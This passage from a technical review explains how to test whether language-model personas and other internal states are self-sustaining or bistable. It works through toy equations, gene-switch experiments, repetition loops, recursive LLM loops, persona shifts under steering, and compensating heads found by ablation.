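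Their comparison of model sizes gives more support to the idea of standing opposition. They chose ablations that removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution in each model of the Pythia family. The smallest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, restored all of it and slightly more. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 logits remained missing. Copy-suppression heads held the margin down by 1.1 logits in the small model and by only 0.2 in the large one, so an ablation could release much less opposition in the large model. But other attention heads also responded more weakly in the large model, and released suppression can't explain that. Whatever the cause, a component that looks dispensable in a small model may not be dispensable in a larger one.

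The final rescaling seems to matter less in the experiments with doses. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that it could explain at most 4.5% of the change in the three counterweights they examined. This is compatible with the 30% from Rushing and Nanda, because swapping an activation for the partner's value doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way deleting it does.

Backup heads are the hardest case for either view. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name movers from GPT-2 small, and the margin fell by only 0.28 from 2.57. When they also removed eight known backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects. They also proved that a perfectly dormant backup can give the same results as an irrelevant component on every measurement of it in the intact model.

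The proof shows that such backups are possible, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 has them. In the equation above, a head with a constant of +0.1 and a slope of −0.1 contributes nothing at a dose of +1 and 0.1 at a dose of 0. It would look dormant in the intact model even though it was connected to the core all along. Of the seven backup heads in the dose experiment on GPT-2 small, five had a reliable negative slope. The other two were the heads that barely changed. However, when Ahmad and colleagues used a different reference for the second intervention, all ten reachable heads had reliable slopes. Standing opposition therefore seems to explain a large part of self-repair, at least in the circuits studied so far, but it hasn't been shown to explain all of it.

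### Several doses and joint ablations

Suppose a research group ablates a persona direction and the persona survives. Before concluding that the direction doesn't matter, the group should measure the dose. It can take pairs of prompts that differ only in the persona, measure each prompt's projection onto the direction, and compute the midpoint and contrast for each pair. If mean ablation leaves the dose at +0.5 on the prompts that matter, it removed only a quarter of the difference between the two personas. The group can then repeat the intervention at +½, 0, −½ and −1 and plot the persona's strength against the dose. It should leave out pairs with a very small contrast, since any fixed replacement could give them an extreme dose.

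If the persona still survives, later components may be compensating for the ablation. To test this, the group can ablate the direction again while holding those components at their values from the intact run. If the persona weakens much more than it did under the first ablation, that would suggest compensation. This test is easiest for the logit of a single token, which is all that most research on self-repair has measured. A persona expressed over a whole reply would need the same comparison at many tokens.

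To find the components that compensate, Gong and colleagues ablate every candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary components already removed. They rank the candidates by how much larger the effect is the second time. In GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model alone. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking was no better than chance at finding the backups, so its success depended on which heads they had removed.

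The group can then ablate the direction and its likely backups together. If the joint loss is much greater than the sum of the separate losses, the parts were compensating for one another. But a joint ablation removes more of the network, so its effect needs to be compared with that of ablating random sets of the same size.

The persona may also have more than one main carrier. In Mistral, Ahmad and colleagues found nine directions that opposed the verdict in the intact model. Eight of them switched to supporting it when they gave both core neurons the strongest dose, compared with four when they dosed only the more influential neuron. A core neuron that isn't dosed still supplies the signal that the later directions respond to.

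A search for components whose effect grows will find backups but can miss counterweights. After the core is ablated, a counterweight opposes the right answer less, so ablating it makes less difference than it did in the intact model, and it ranks near the bottom. The group should therefore also look for components whose effect shrinks, and check whether they had been suppressing the persona.

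## What bistability is and how to test for it

A persona is bistable if the same conditions can leave the model in either of two self-sustaining states. A persona might last for many replies and shape all of them without being bistable, so a test for bistability has to vary the model's history while keeping the present conditions the same.

### One equation with two stable states

A system with a single variable is enough to show what such a test should find:

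$$x(t+1) = \tanh(w\,x(t) + u).$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ is an external input, and $w$ is the strength of the state's feedback on itself. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between −1 and 1.

A fixed point is a value $x^*$ that the equation maps to itself, so that $x^* = \tanh(wx^* + u)$. It is stable if the system returns to it from nearby. The slope of the curve at the fixed point is $w(1 - x^{*2})$, and each step multiplies a small distance from the fixed point by about the absolute value of this slope. The distance therefore shrinks if the slope is between −1 and 1 and grows if the slope is above 1 or below −1. With many variables, a matrix called the Jacobian replaces the slope, and Farid gives the corresponding condition for stability, that all the matrix's eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle.

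With $w = 2$ and $u = 0$, zero is a fixed point, but the slope there is 2, so any small deviation doubles with each step. Starting from 0.5, the next values are 0.762, 0.909, 0.949 and 0.956, and they settle near 0.957. The slope at that point is about 0.17, so it is stable. By symmetry, −0.957 is stable too. Every positive starting value leads to 0.957 and every negative one to −0.957. These two sets are the basins of the two attractors, and the unstable point at zero is the boundary between them.

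Now suppose the system is in its lower state and someone slowly raises $u$. The lower state moves up and the boundary moves down. At $u = 0.3$ they are at −0.91 and −0.31. They eventually meet and disappear, leaving only the upper state. At the meeting point the slope is exactly 1, so

$$w(1 - x^2) = 1, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x = \pm\sqrt{1 - 1/w} = \pm 0.707.$$

Inverting the tanh in the fixed-point equation gives the input at which this happens:

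$$u = \operatorname{artanh}(x) - wx.$$

For $x = -0.707$ this is $-0.881 + 1.414 = 0.533$. The system therefore jumps to the upper state when $u$ rises past 0.533 and stays there until $u$ falls past −0.533. Between these two values it can be in either state, depending only on its history. This is hysteresis, and the switching points are about 1.07 apart.

The gap narrows as the feedback weakens, from about 0.11 at $w = 1.2$ to zero at $w = 1$. At $w = 0.95$ and $u = 0$, a small deviation from zero shrinks by 5% per step, and the resting value of $x$ changes twenty times as fast as $u$. Feedback slightly too weak to produce two stable states should therefore still produce slow decay and a steep response.

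### Starting from both sides

The classic demonstration comes from the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which can switch on a set of genes for digesting lactose. One of these genes codes for a pump that brings lactose and similar molecules into the cell, where they keep the genes switched on. In *Multistability in the lactose utilization network of Escherichia coli* (2004), Ozbudak, Thattai and colleagues used TMG, a lactose-like molecule that the cells take up but can't digest, and made the cells glow green when the genes were on.

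They grew some cells without TMG, so that the genes were off, and others with a lot of it, so that the genes were fully on. They then kept both groups at the same new concentration for 20 hours and measured about 1,000 cells from each. Below 3 micromolar, the cells ended up off regardless of their starting state, and above 30 micromolar they ended up on. In between, most cells kept their starting state, except near the two thresholds, where some switched.

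At 18 micromolar, for example, a population that had started in the off state contained both on and off cells, and the on cells were over a hundred times as bright as the off cells. No cell was at an intermediate level, but the population's average brightness would have changed smoothly with the concentration. Averaging a persona score over many conversations could hide a switch in the same way.

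Holding the concentration constant matters as much as using two starting points. If the concentration had still been changing when the researchers measured the cells, a difference between the groups might only have meant that one was lagging behind. *Transcriptional Infidelity Promotes Heritable Phenotypic Change in a Bistable Gene Network* describes work by Novick and Weiner that had shown the same dependence on starting state in *E. coli* decades earlier. They called the intermediate level a "maintenance" concentration because it keeps cells on if they already have the pump but doesn't switch on cells that lack it.

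Ozbudak and colleagues also showed that feedback doesn't guarantee a switch. They gave cells extra pieces of DNA that bind the repressor protein, leaving less of it to keep the genes off. In normal cells, full activity was about 170 times the repressed level. With about 25 extra pieces per cell, the ratio was only 5 and the hysteresis was gone. Their mathematical model had predicted that hysteresis would disappear below a ratio of 9. The response was still steep, with a Hill coefficient of about 6, so roughly doubling the concentration took the genes from 10% to 90% of full activity. Someone who only raised the concentration could easily have mistaken this sharp rise for a switch.

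### Sweeping the input up and down

A researcher can also use one system instead of separate groups, raising the input through its whole range, then lowering it, and recording where the system switches each way. In the persona example, the input might be the strength of steering. But any system with some inertia lags behind a changing input, so it will appear to switch late in both directions.

Consider a system that only decays slowly and has one stable state for each input:

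$$x(t+1) = 0.95\,x(t) + 0.05\,u(t).$$

If $u$ rises by $r$ per step, $x$ lags $u$ by $r/0.05$, the amount $u$ changes in 20 steps. So $x$ crosses zero late on the way up and equally late on the way down. The table compares the resulting gap between the two crossings with that of the bistable system at $w = 2$.

| Change in $u$ per step | Gap with slow decay | Gap with two stable states |
|---|---|---|
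| 0.01 | 0.4 | 1.30 |
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 1.12 |
| 0.0001 | 0.004 | 1.08 |

The bistable system also switches late when the sweep is fast, because it takes time to move to the other state. But its gap approaches 1.07 as the sweep slows down, while the gap of the decaying system approaches zero. A single sweep can't distinguish the two systems, so the researcher needs to repeat it at lower speeds and check whether the gap levels off above zero.

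### Pulses of rising size

In a bistable system, a brief pulse should have a permanent effect if it is large enough to push the state across the boundary, and no lasting effect otherwise. With $w = 2$ and $u = 0$, suppose the state is −0.957 and the input rises to $p$ for one step. The next state is $\tanh(-1.915 + p)$. A pulse of 1.8 moves the state to −0.11, and it then returns to −0.957. A pulse of 2.0 moves it to 0.085, and it then continues to 0.957. The threshold is a pulse of 1.915, much higher than the switching point of 0.533, because the pulse lasts only one step and the state has little time to move.

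Recovery should also be slowest just below the boundary. After a pulse of 1.0, the system falls back below −0.9 within three steps, but after a pulse of 1.9 it takes eight. In the system with slow decay, a pulse of any size fades, and a larger one starts from a higher value.

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, ran this test on a recurrent neural network of 1,000 units trained to store three independent bits. A brief pulse of +1 or −1 on one of three inputs set the corresponding bit, and the network had to hold that value until the next pulse on the same input. They then searched for fixed points, which are states where the network's speed of change is zero, starting from 600 states the network had passed through while performing the task.

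They found 26 fixed points, including eight attractors, one for each combination of three bits. Most of the others were saddles, which attract from almost every direction but repel along one. When the researchers raised the size of a pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps, the network came closer to a saddle and finally crossed into the neighbouring memory. So the saddle played the same role as the zero in the equation above. The network developed these states through training, without anyone designing them.

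Inagaki and colleagues (2019) studied mice that had to remember during a delay which direction to lick, while activity in part of their motor cortex gradually built up. The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* sets out several possible explanations for this build-up: the activity might be drifting along a continuous range of stable values, settling towards one of a few separate attractors, or following an attractor that some outside input was moving. The researchers used brief pulses of light to disturb the activity during the delay. It either recovered quickly to the side it had been on or switched to the other side, and when it switched, the mouse tended to lick in the wrong direction.

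The review takes this as support for separate attractors moved by an outside input. Conditions are then no longer constant, so the comparison is more complicated than in the equation. The disturbed activity has to return to where it would have been at that moment without the disturbance, not to where it was before. The same problem arises when a researcher disturbs a language model in the middle of a reply, because the text keeps growing.

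### Two peaks in the data

Bimodality, meaning two peaks in the distribution of a measurement, is the easiest sign of bistability to look for, but it is weak evidence because a system with no memory can also produce it. One such system is $x(t+1) = \tanh(20\,u(t))$, with $u$ uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. About 93% of its readings will be beyond ±0.9, forming two tall peaks with almost nothing between them, even though each input has exactly one possible result. A persona score could have two peaks for the same reason if the prompts vary and the score rises steeply between mild and strong ones.

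Fixing the input removes this explanation, but randomness inside the system can still produce two peaks. To and Maheshri (2010) built a gene circuit in yeast whose cells fell into two groups under the same conditions. *Genetic Toggle Switch in the Absence of Cooperative Binding* (2015) cites their work as experimental evidence that noise can produce bimodality in a system that would have only one stable state without noise. *Nonlatching positive feedback enables robust bimodality by decoupling expression noise* describes another case, in which feedback leaves HIV's genes on in some cells and off in others without locking them on. If a gene makes protein in rare, large bursts, most cells will contain little protein at any moment and some will contain a lot, although no cell stays in the second group.

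A circuit's design doesn't show whether it is bistable either. In simple models of such circuits, two stable states require several proteins to help one another bind to the DNA. But Hsu, Jaquet and colleagues found real bistability without this cooperation when the proteins paired up (*Protein Dimerization Generates Bistability in Positive Feedback Loops*, 2016).

Bistability does not always produce two peaks in the readings. If every run starts on the same side of the boundary between the two states and the disturbances are small, all the readings will cluster around one state. To find the other, the researcher has to start a run on the other side or push the system across the boundary.

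In a noisy system, the comparison from both sides is between proportions. *Relatively slow stochastic gene-state switching in the presence of positive feedback* makes this comparison in a model of the lactose genes. It starts one population of cells with the genes on and another with them off, then compares the proportion of cells that are off in each after a set time. The result can depend on the time chosen. If cells switch each way with a probability of 1% per hour, the two proportions will still differ by 67 percentage points after 20 hours, but by less than 2 after 200.

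### States that last but aren't stable

Slow movement can look like stability even without noise. Just above the switching point, the lower state of the equation no longer exists, but the system still slows down where that state used to be. Farid calls this remnant a "ghost". At $u = 0.534$, a system that starts at −0.957 takes about a hundred steps to reach the upper state and spends most of them near −0.7. Anyone who stopped watching after fifty steps would wrongly conclude that the lower state was stable.

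Watching for longer or pushing the state in both directions would correct the mistake. A stable state recovers from a small push either way, whereas a push towards the exit makes the system leave a ghost sooner. A researcher could also move the input further past the switching point. The delay before the system leaves a ghost is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the distance past that point, so quadrupling the distance should roughly halve the delay.

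Noise makes the distinction less clear. Sussillo and Barak point out that it might make a fixed point and a very slow point impossible to tell apart. If noise can occasionally push the system over the boundary, even a real attractor holds it only for a limited time. *Is Transcriptional Regulation of Metabolic Pathways an Optimal Strategy for Fitness?* makes this point about cells, where random effects in principle make both states of a bistable system temporary, though the time before a spontaneous switch varies greatly.

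The waiting time depends strongly on the amount of noise. For a particle in a valley whose rim is $\Delta U$ above the bottom, with noise of intensity $D$, Farid gives the standard result that the average time to escape is proportional to

$$e^{\Delta U / D}.$$

With $\Delta U = 0.25$, halving the noise from 0.05 to 0.025 multiplies the wait by about 150. In a simulation with 400 particles at each noise level, Farid estimated a barrier of 0.23 from the escape times, close to the true value of 0.25. Measuring escape times at several noise levels is therefore one way to estimate how well separated two states are.

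Noise also limits how slowly a researcher should sweep. If a sweep takes much longer than the usual wait before a spontaneous switch, the system will switch in both directions before it reaches the end of the gap, and the gap will shrink. For a noisy system, the researcher should look for a range of sweep speeds, slower than the system's ordinary movements but faster than its spontaneous switches, over which the gap stays about the same.

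### The three tests on four small systems

The four simple systems below have known rules, and testing them shows how the results of persistence, ablation and bistability tests can differ. In each system, $x$ is the measured internal state and the output stands for behaviour.

| System | Rule for the next $x$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Slow decay | $0.95x + 0.05u$ | $x$ |
| Used switch | $\tanh(2x + u)$ | $x$ |
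| Unread switch | $\tanh(2x + u)$ | $u$ |
| Steep threshold | $\tanh(20u)$ | $x$ |

Each system starts at zero and receives an input of 1 for 100 steps, then 0. The persistence test measures $x$ 10 and 100 steps after the input returns to 0. The ablation test repeats the run with $x$ held at zero and compares the outputs at the end of the input. The bistability test sweeps $u$ up and down by 0.0001 per step and measures the gap between the points where $x$ changes sign.

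| System | $x$ after 10 steps | $x$ after 100 steps | Output without and with ablation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decay | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.99, 0 | 0.004 |
| Used switch | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99, 0 | 1.08 |
| Unread switch | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1, 1 | 1.08 |
| Steep threshold | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | less than 0.001 |

Only the used switch passes all three tests. The slow decay passes the persistence test after 10 steps but fails it after 100, so researchers have to specify how long they expect the state to last. It passes the ablation test at either interval but fails the bistability test because it has no second stable state. The steep threshold passes only the ablation test, which shows that a state can affect behaviour without lasting or being bistable.

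The unread switch is the most misleading for anyone who relies on a probe. Its state lasts indefinitely, recovers from small pushes and shows perfect hysteresis, but removing it would not change the output. A researcher who swept the input and measured only the output would not detect the switch.

A switch has an effect only if another part of the system uses its output. Suarez-Perez, Harish and Hansel (2021), in *Network mechanisms of working memory*, describe a model of how a monkey might remember the direction of a cue. One group of neurons is a bistable switch that records only that there was a cue. A second group represents the direction, but needs input from the switch to stay active once the cue is gone. A pulse of 0.3 seconds turns the switch on, and an inhibitory pulse three seconds later turns it off and ends the memory. Without the connection between the two groups, the switch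 would behave the same way, but the direction would be lost as soon as the cue disappeared.

Every bistable system in the table persists, because bistability at a given input means that, without noise, the state lasts at that input. But a persistence test may return the system to a different input. Suppose the used switch normally receives an input of −0.7, outside the range where it has two states. If a researcher puts it in its upper state and then restores the normal input, $x$ becomes negative within seven steps. The switch would fail a persistence test at that input even though it is bistable at $u = 0$. Passing one test therefore does not guarantee passing another unless the researcher has matched the conditions.

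### Zeroing a state once or holding it at zero

The ablations in the table held $x$ at zero at every step, which is a different experiment from setting it to zero once. Suppose the used switch is at 0.957 with no input, and a researcher sets $x$ to zero once and then lets the system run. Zero is the boundary between the basins, so the system will stay there only if nothing disturbs it. A disturbance of +0.001 doubles with each step, and after a dozen steps $x$ is back above 0.94. A disturbance of −0.001 takes $x$ to the opposite state just as quickly.

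If such disturbances are equally likely in both directions, half the runs will recover fully, and the researcher might conclude that the state was unimportant or that other components had repaired the damage. In the other half, the output will change sign, which looks like a larger effect than removal would produce. If a weak positive input remains, every run will recover. None of these outcomes shows what the output would be without the state.

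For the slow decay, zeroing $x$ once removes the state, because $x$ stays at zero if the input is gone. Zeroing the state once and holding it at zero give different results when the system can rebuild the state from what is left, so a researcher should try both. If the behaviour returns after a single zeroing but is absent while the state is held at zero, then the behaviour depends on the state and the system can restore that state.

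Holding the state $x$ at zero still has the usual weakness of zero ablation, because the switch never rests at zero in normal use. Holding $x$ at −0.957 instead puts the system in its other normal state, which is closer to a resample ablation.

### Properties that come in degrees

Many real properties vary continuously, so they have no second stable state. A model could be more or less confident in an answer, or write more or less formally, and there is no obvious reason to expect intermediate levels to be unstable. Failing the bistability test is therefore evidence only against the claim that a property is a switch, since a property that isn't a switch can still exist and influence behaviour.

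A property can take continuous values and still persist for a long time. Sussillo and Barak trained a second network, of 100 units, to output the average of the last two pulses it had received, whatever their sizes. The network therefore had to store two numbers that could each take a range of values. They found that it stored them on a two-dimensional surface of very slow points. If something moved the network's state off this surface, the state returned quickly, but it drifted along the surface so slowly that the stored numbers barely changed during a trial of about 30 seconds. The researchers had to run the network for 1,000 seconds to make the drift visible.

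Brains seem to contain similar arrangements. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, studied neurons in the hypothalamus of male mice. During aggression, the activity of these neurons approximately follows a line of stable states, so it can settle at many different levels. Yang, Inagaki and colleagues (2025), in *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing*, describe a circuit for timing movements that behaves as an integrator, meaning it adds up its input over time and so can reach any value in a range.

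Pulses can distinguish such a continuous memory from a switch. After pulses of ten different sizes, a switch will be in one of two states, while a continuous memory will hold up to ten different values. In a continuous memory, the effect of a small push along the line of stable states should last, and the effect of a push in any other direction should fade. In the model by Suarez-Perez and colleagues, the remembered direction can be any angle, but the memory as a whole depends on a switch. The network would therefore fail a test for two stable directions but pass a test for two stable states in whether it remembers anything at all.

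## Evidence for bistability in language models

A system can settle into one of two states only if the same rule keeps acting on it. A forward pass doesn't meet this condition, because it ends after a fixed number of different layers. Researchers can only measure how much the pass stretches or shrinks a perturbation, as Farid did on the 12-layer Pythia-160M. The small perturbations that grew fastest over the whole pass grew by about 80% per layer, or roughly a thousandfold in total, though this may partly reflect growth in the residual stream itself. The stable regions within a forward pass have sharp boundaries, but each input leads to a single result.

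Generation is a more promising place to look for bistability, since the model repeatedly processes its own output with the same weights. Looped models, which apply one block of layers many times to the same tokens, can also have true fixed points. In either case, convincing evidence would come from the two-sided starts, slow sweeps and pulses described in the previous section.

### Repetition loops

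Language models sometimes repeat a phrase or sentence until they reach the length limit. This happens mostly at low temperatures. Temperature is the number by which the software divides the logits before converting them into probabilities. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token. At any higher temperature, the model has some chance of leaving the loop at each token.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that continues the loop and one that leaves it, and the first has the higher logit by a gap of $\Delta$. At temperature $T$, the probability of leaving and the average wait are

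$$P(\text{leave}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta/T}}, \qquad \text{mean wait} = 1+e^{\Delta/T}\ \text{tokens}.$$

The chance of leaving the loop is the same at every token, so the model will leave eventually. With a gap of 5, the mean wait is about 149 tokens at temperature 1 and about 22,000 at temperature 0.5. At the lower temperature, fewer than 1% of 200-token replies would contain an escape, so someone who read a few dozen would probably think the loop was permanent.

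In a real vocabulary, thousands of tokens could end the loop, and the gap differs between positions in the loop. Farid shows that at low temperatures the smallest gap mostly determines the probability of leaving during one cycle, which is roughly proportional to $e^{-\Delta_{\min}/T}$. This is the same law as for the particle in a valley, with the logit gap as the height of the rim and temperature as the noise. It follows almost directly from how the software turns logits into probabilities, so it would hold for any model with a constant gap.

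To measure how the gap changes as a loop repeats, Farid had GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M continue 40 prompts for 320 tokens at temperature zero. In each model, 37 of the 40 continuations ended in a loop, typically 22 or 23 tokens long. In GPT-2, the median of the smallest gap in each cycle rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth, so each repetition tends to make the next one more likely.

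If the gap grew by a fixed amount with every cycle, the chance of leaving the loop would fall so quickly that the model might never leave, even at a high temperature. If the gap levels off, the model is certain to leave eventually, and a curve that levels off fitted best for 21 of 36 loops in GPT-2 and 26 of 37 in Pythia-160M, with median limits of 4.2 and 3.6. These loops therefore last a long time but not forever, and they look less stable the longer one watches. The temperature at which a typical GPT-2 loop has an even chance of surviving was 0.67 for a single cycle and 0.40 for 1,024 cycles. This temperature also rises with model size, and for 16 cycles it was 0.43 in Pythia-70M and 0.64 in Pythia-1B.

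At a given temperature, a bistable model would stay in a loop if it started in one and stay out if it started outside. Two of Farid's measurements, made for another purpose, come close to testing this. At a temperature of about 0.53, loops that had formed in GPT-2 at temperature zero had a median chance of one half of lasting to the end of the 320 tokens. When GPT-2 started from the prompt alone, half of its replies ended in a loop at a temperature of about 0.43. Between these temperatures, the outcome seems to depend on the starting state. The two temperatures are closer for Pythia-160M, at 0.48 and 0.45.

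However, the replies that started from the prompt were 200 tokens long, while the existing loops had varying numbers of tokens left. The two groups may also differ only because the runs were too short for them to switch. In one GPT-2 run at temperature 0.55, the text entered two loops, stayed in each for more than a hundred tokens and left both. Longer runs at a fixed temperature would show whether the difference between the groups lasts much longer than those loops did.

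Farid's calculation also counts a single different token as an escape, but a stable state should recover from such a small disturbance. Two results suggest that the repetitive state does recover. When Farid raised the temperature each time a loop appeared, the share of replies that ended in an exact loop fell from 68% to 6%, but 94% were still repetitive. Returning to the first token of the loop and sampling again removed every exact loop, but 91% of replies were still repetitive. Farid attributes this to the context, which still contains the text that keeps the model repeating itself. If so, the basin is wider than the exact loop, and the escape times underestimate how long the model stays in it.

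The second state is harder to identify because coherent text keeps changing, and nobody has shown that it returns to one particular pattern after a disturbance. Farid conjectures that prompts that lead to loops and prompts that don't are in separate basins. It would help to sweep the temperature during generation, lowering it until a loop forms and then raising it until the text becomes varied again, and to repeat this at several speeds.

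Newer models may also get stuck without repeating text exactly. Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, produced no exact loops on 18 maths problems at temperature 0.2, but on 13 of them it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words until it ran out of tokens.

### Pushing a recursive loop

Researchers can also create a feedback loop by giving a model its own output as the next input. Farid cites Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that a repeatedly paraphrased text ends up alternating between two versions. This is a single attractor with two points, since every run visits both versions. Bistability would require some runs to settle on one version and some on the other.

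Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, tested how much inserted text it takes to change where a recursive LLM loop ends up. The main model, GPT-4o-mini, ran for 30 steps, and the software added each output to a transcript. At one step, Kaplanski inserted 5 to 400 tokens that looked like a natural continuation. A clustering algorithm grouped the texts by similarity, and Kaplanski checked whether the run ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run with the same prompt.

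A disturbance of about 40 tokens was enough for half of the runs to end in a different cluster. But two undisturbed runs with the same prompt also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, because the software chooses tokens at random. So the 40-token disturbance added only about 15 percentage points. The largest effect was 32 points, at 400 tokens.

A loop can end in a different cluster even if the insertion didn't move it there, so Kaplanski also counted runs that left their original cluster at the insertion and were still outside it at the end. A stricter count included only those that ended in the cluster they first moved to.

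| What the loop remembers | Tokens inserted | Still outside the original cluster | Still in the same new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 12,000 characters | 400 | 36% | about 16% |
| Whole transcript | 400 | about 50% | – |
| Whole transcript | 1,500 | 75–80% | about 50% |

The loop with the shorter memory gives the better test of bistability. By the last step it has usually lost the inserted text, much as a pulse test returns the input to normal. The other loop still contains the inserted text and may stay in its new cluster only because of that text. The relevant figures are therefore 36% and 16%, which need to be compared with how often an undisturbed loop leaves its cluster over the same steps.

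With the whole transcript, the share still in the same new cluster fell from 51% at 1,500 tokens to 32% at 2,000. This dip seems to be mostly an artefact rather than evidence that a larger push has a less lasting effect. Roughly half of it arises because, at the step of the insertion, most of the text that determined the new cluster was Kaplanski's rather than the model's. When Kaplanski ran the loops for another 50 steps, the dip shrank by 73%, and what remained was compatible with zero.

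The way the software updates the text can create a similar artefact. In loops where each output replaced the previous text, nearly every run switched after an insertion. This would have happened with any model, because the inserted text became the next state. When the model saw the insertion for one step but it did not become the next state, only 12 to 32% of runs switched.

Kaplanski's study goes further than most in using pulses of different sizes, an undisturbed baseline and a longer follow-up. Its weak point is that a clustering algorithm can divide texts into groups even if they vary continuously, so a boundary between clusters needn't be a boundary between basins. One could check this by starting loops from texts close to a boundary and seeing whether they move away from it on both sides. The 35% baseline is also ambiguous. The undisturbed runs may have settled into different states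 early on, which would suggest several attractors, or they may have wandered between clusters throughout. Following each run step by step would distinguish the two.

### Sudden changes of persona

A persona can appear suddenly as examples are added to a prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, including narcissism and moral nihilism. The prompts contained up to 128 example questions about whether the model would say a given statement, each with an answer that fitted the persona. As the number of examples grew, the probability that the model answered the next question in keeping with the persona changed slowly at first, then rose steeply and levelled off. Steering towards the persona reduced the number of examples needed for the steep rise,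 and steering away increased it.

A bistable system would look like this on the upward half of a sweep. But Bigelow and colleagues explain the curve as an ordinary Bayesian update, in which the model gradually becomes convinced that the persona is the right one:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, $m$ is the steering strength and $N$ is the number of examples. The constant $b$ represents the model's initial belief, and $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less.

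For example, if $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the probability without steering is 12% after 16 examples, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, the probability reaches 50% after 16 examples instead of 36. With constants fitted to the real model, the equation's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour.

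The equation gives exactly one probability for each combination of $N$ and $m$, so a steep rise can occur without a second stable state. But the good fit doesn't rule out bistability, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many contexts, which could hide jumps in individual runs. All their examples also favoured the persona, so they followed the change in only one direction.

A natural next step is to raise the steering strength and then lower it. This sweep must take place within one conversation that keeps the model's replies. If every measurement uses a fresh copy of the same prompt, nothing carries over, so the two directions must give the same curve. But within one conversation, the Bayesian equation also predicts a gap between the two curves, because the model's own replies act as further examples.

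With the constants above and no examples, steering has to add 6 to the log odds before the persona becomes more likely than not. If the model then writes 16 replies in the persona, and each counts as much as a supplied example, the replies add 4. The persona then remains more likely than not until steering contributes less than 2. A slower sweep leaves time for more replies, so the gap between these two thresholds could widen, whereas a gap due to simple lag would shrink.

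To find the cause of the gap, researchers could run the sweep with scripted replies. They would raise the steering strength in one conversation and lower it in another, but use the same text in both. Any difference at the same steering strength would have to come from something other than the text, such as keys and values computed under different steering. If the gap disappears, the persona was persisting through the text of the conversation.

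They could then go back to using the model's own replies, stop both sweeps at the same intermediate strength and let the conversations continue. If one group stays in the persona, the other stays out of it, and both recover from small disturbances, the conversation as a whole has two self-sustaining states. It could have two such states even if every reply follows the Bayesian equation, because each reply becomes evidence for the next.

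A simpler test, without steering, gives the model 32 examples that fit the persona and 32 that contradict it, with either set first. Bigelow and colleagues' equation for the evidence depends only on how many examples fit, so the order shouldn't matter. If a persona tends to hold once it is established, it should be stronger when its examples come first. If the model simply gives more weight to recent text, the persona should be stronger when its examples come last.

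### Models that settle by design

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, built a language model around fixed points. They cite Blayney and colleagues (2026), who found that looped language models converge to a fixed point for the vast majority of tokens. In their own "Attractor Model", an ordinary transformer first proposes an output vector $y_0$ for each token. A second module then revises the vector repeatedly,

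$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, y_0),$$

until further revisions make almost no difference. In a version with 60 million parameters, this happened for 99.7% of tokens, after an average of 8.4 revisions.

Convergence shows that the module has a stable state for a given input, but a bistable module would have two for the same input. This is unusually easy to test because the input $y_0$ is separate from the state $y_t$. A researcher could keep $y_0$ fixed, start the module from many different vectors and check whether it always settles in the same state. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad compared starting points and found that 71% of tokens converged when the module started from zero and 79% when it started from random noise. But they trained a separate model for each starting point, so the comparison doesn't show whether one model can settle in two different states for the same input.

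Training a model to converge might prevent bistability. If every revision brought all possible states closer together, each input could have only one fixed point. But if revisions did this only near that fixed point, there could be others further away. These would be hard to notice in normal use, because the trained models' first proposal is already so close to a fixed point that skipping the revisions barely affects the predictions.

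One variant of the model would need several stable states because its module received the proposal only as its starting point. If all starting points led to the same fixed point, the model would make the same prediction for every prompt. However, only 12.4% of tokens converged, so the module may have retained information about the prompt only because its state had not finished decaying.

### Hysteresis from an added mood variable

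Developers can also add a lasting state to the software around a model. Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, did this with a mood variable $a_t$. After each turn, a simple word-based program estimates the mood of the conversation, $\hat a_t$, and the software updates the variable:

$$u_{t+1} = \mu u_t + (1-\mu)(\hat a_t - a_t), \qquad a_{t+1} = a_t + u_{t+1}.$$

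The software then describes the mood in the language model's prompt. The number $\mu$ sets the inertia. With $\mu=0$, the variable takes the value of the latest estimate, and with a higher $\mu$ it keeps moving in its previous direction for longer.

Subaharan tested for hysteresis in a scripted 25-turn conversation that became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. The measure was the area between the mood's path down to its lowest point and its path afterwards.

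For a constant estimate, the update rule has only one resting point, $a=\hat a$ with $u=0$, whatever the inertia. For $\mu$ between 0 and 1, the mood oscillates around this point, and the oscillations shrink by an average factor of $\sqrt{\mu}$ per turn. The table shows the resulting half-lives next to Subaharan's results from five runs at each setting.

| Inertia $\mu$ | Half-life at a constant estimate | Hysteresis area | Runs in which the mood recovered |
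|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | less than one turn | 4.36 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.8 | about 6 turns | 6.85 | 5 of 5 |
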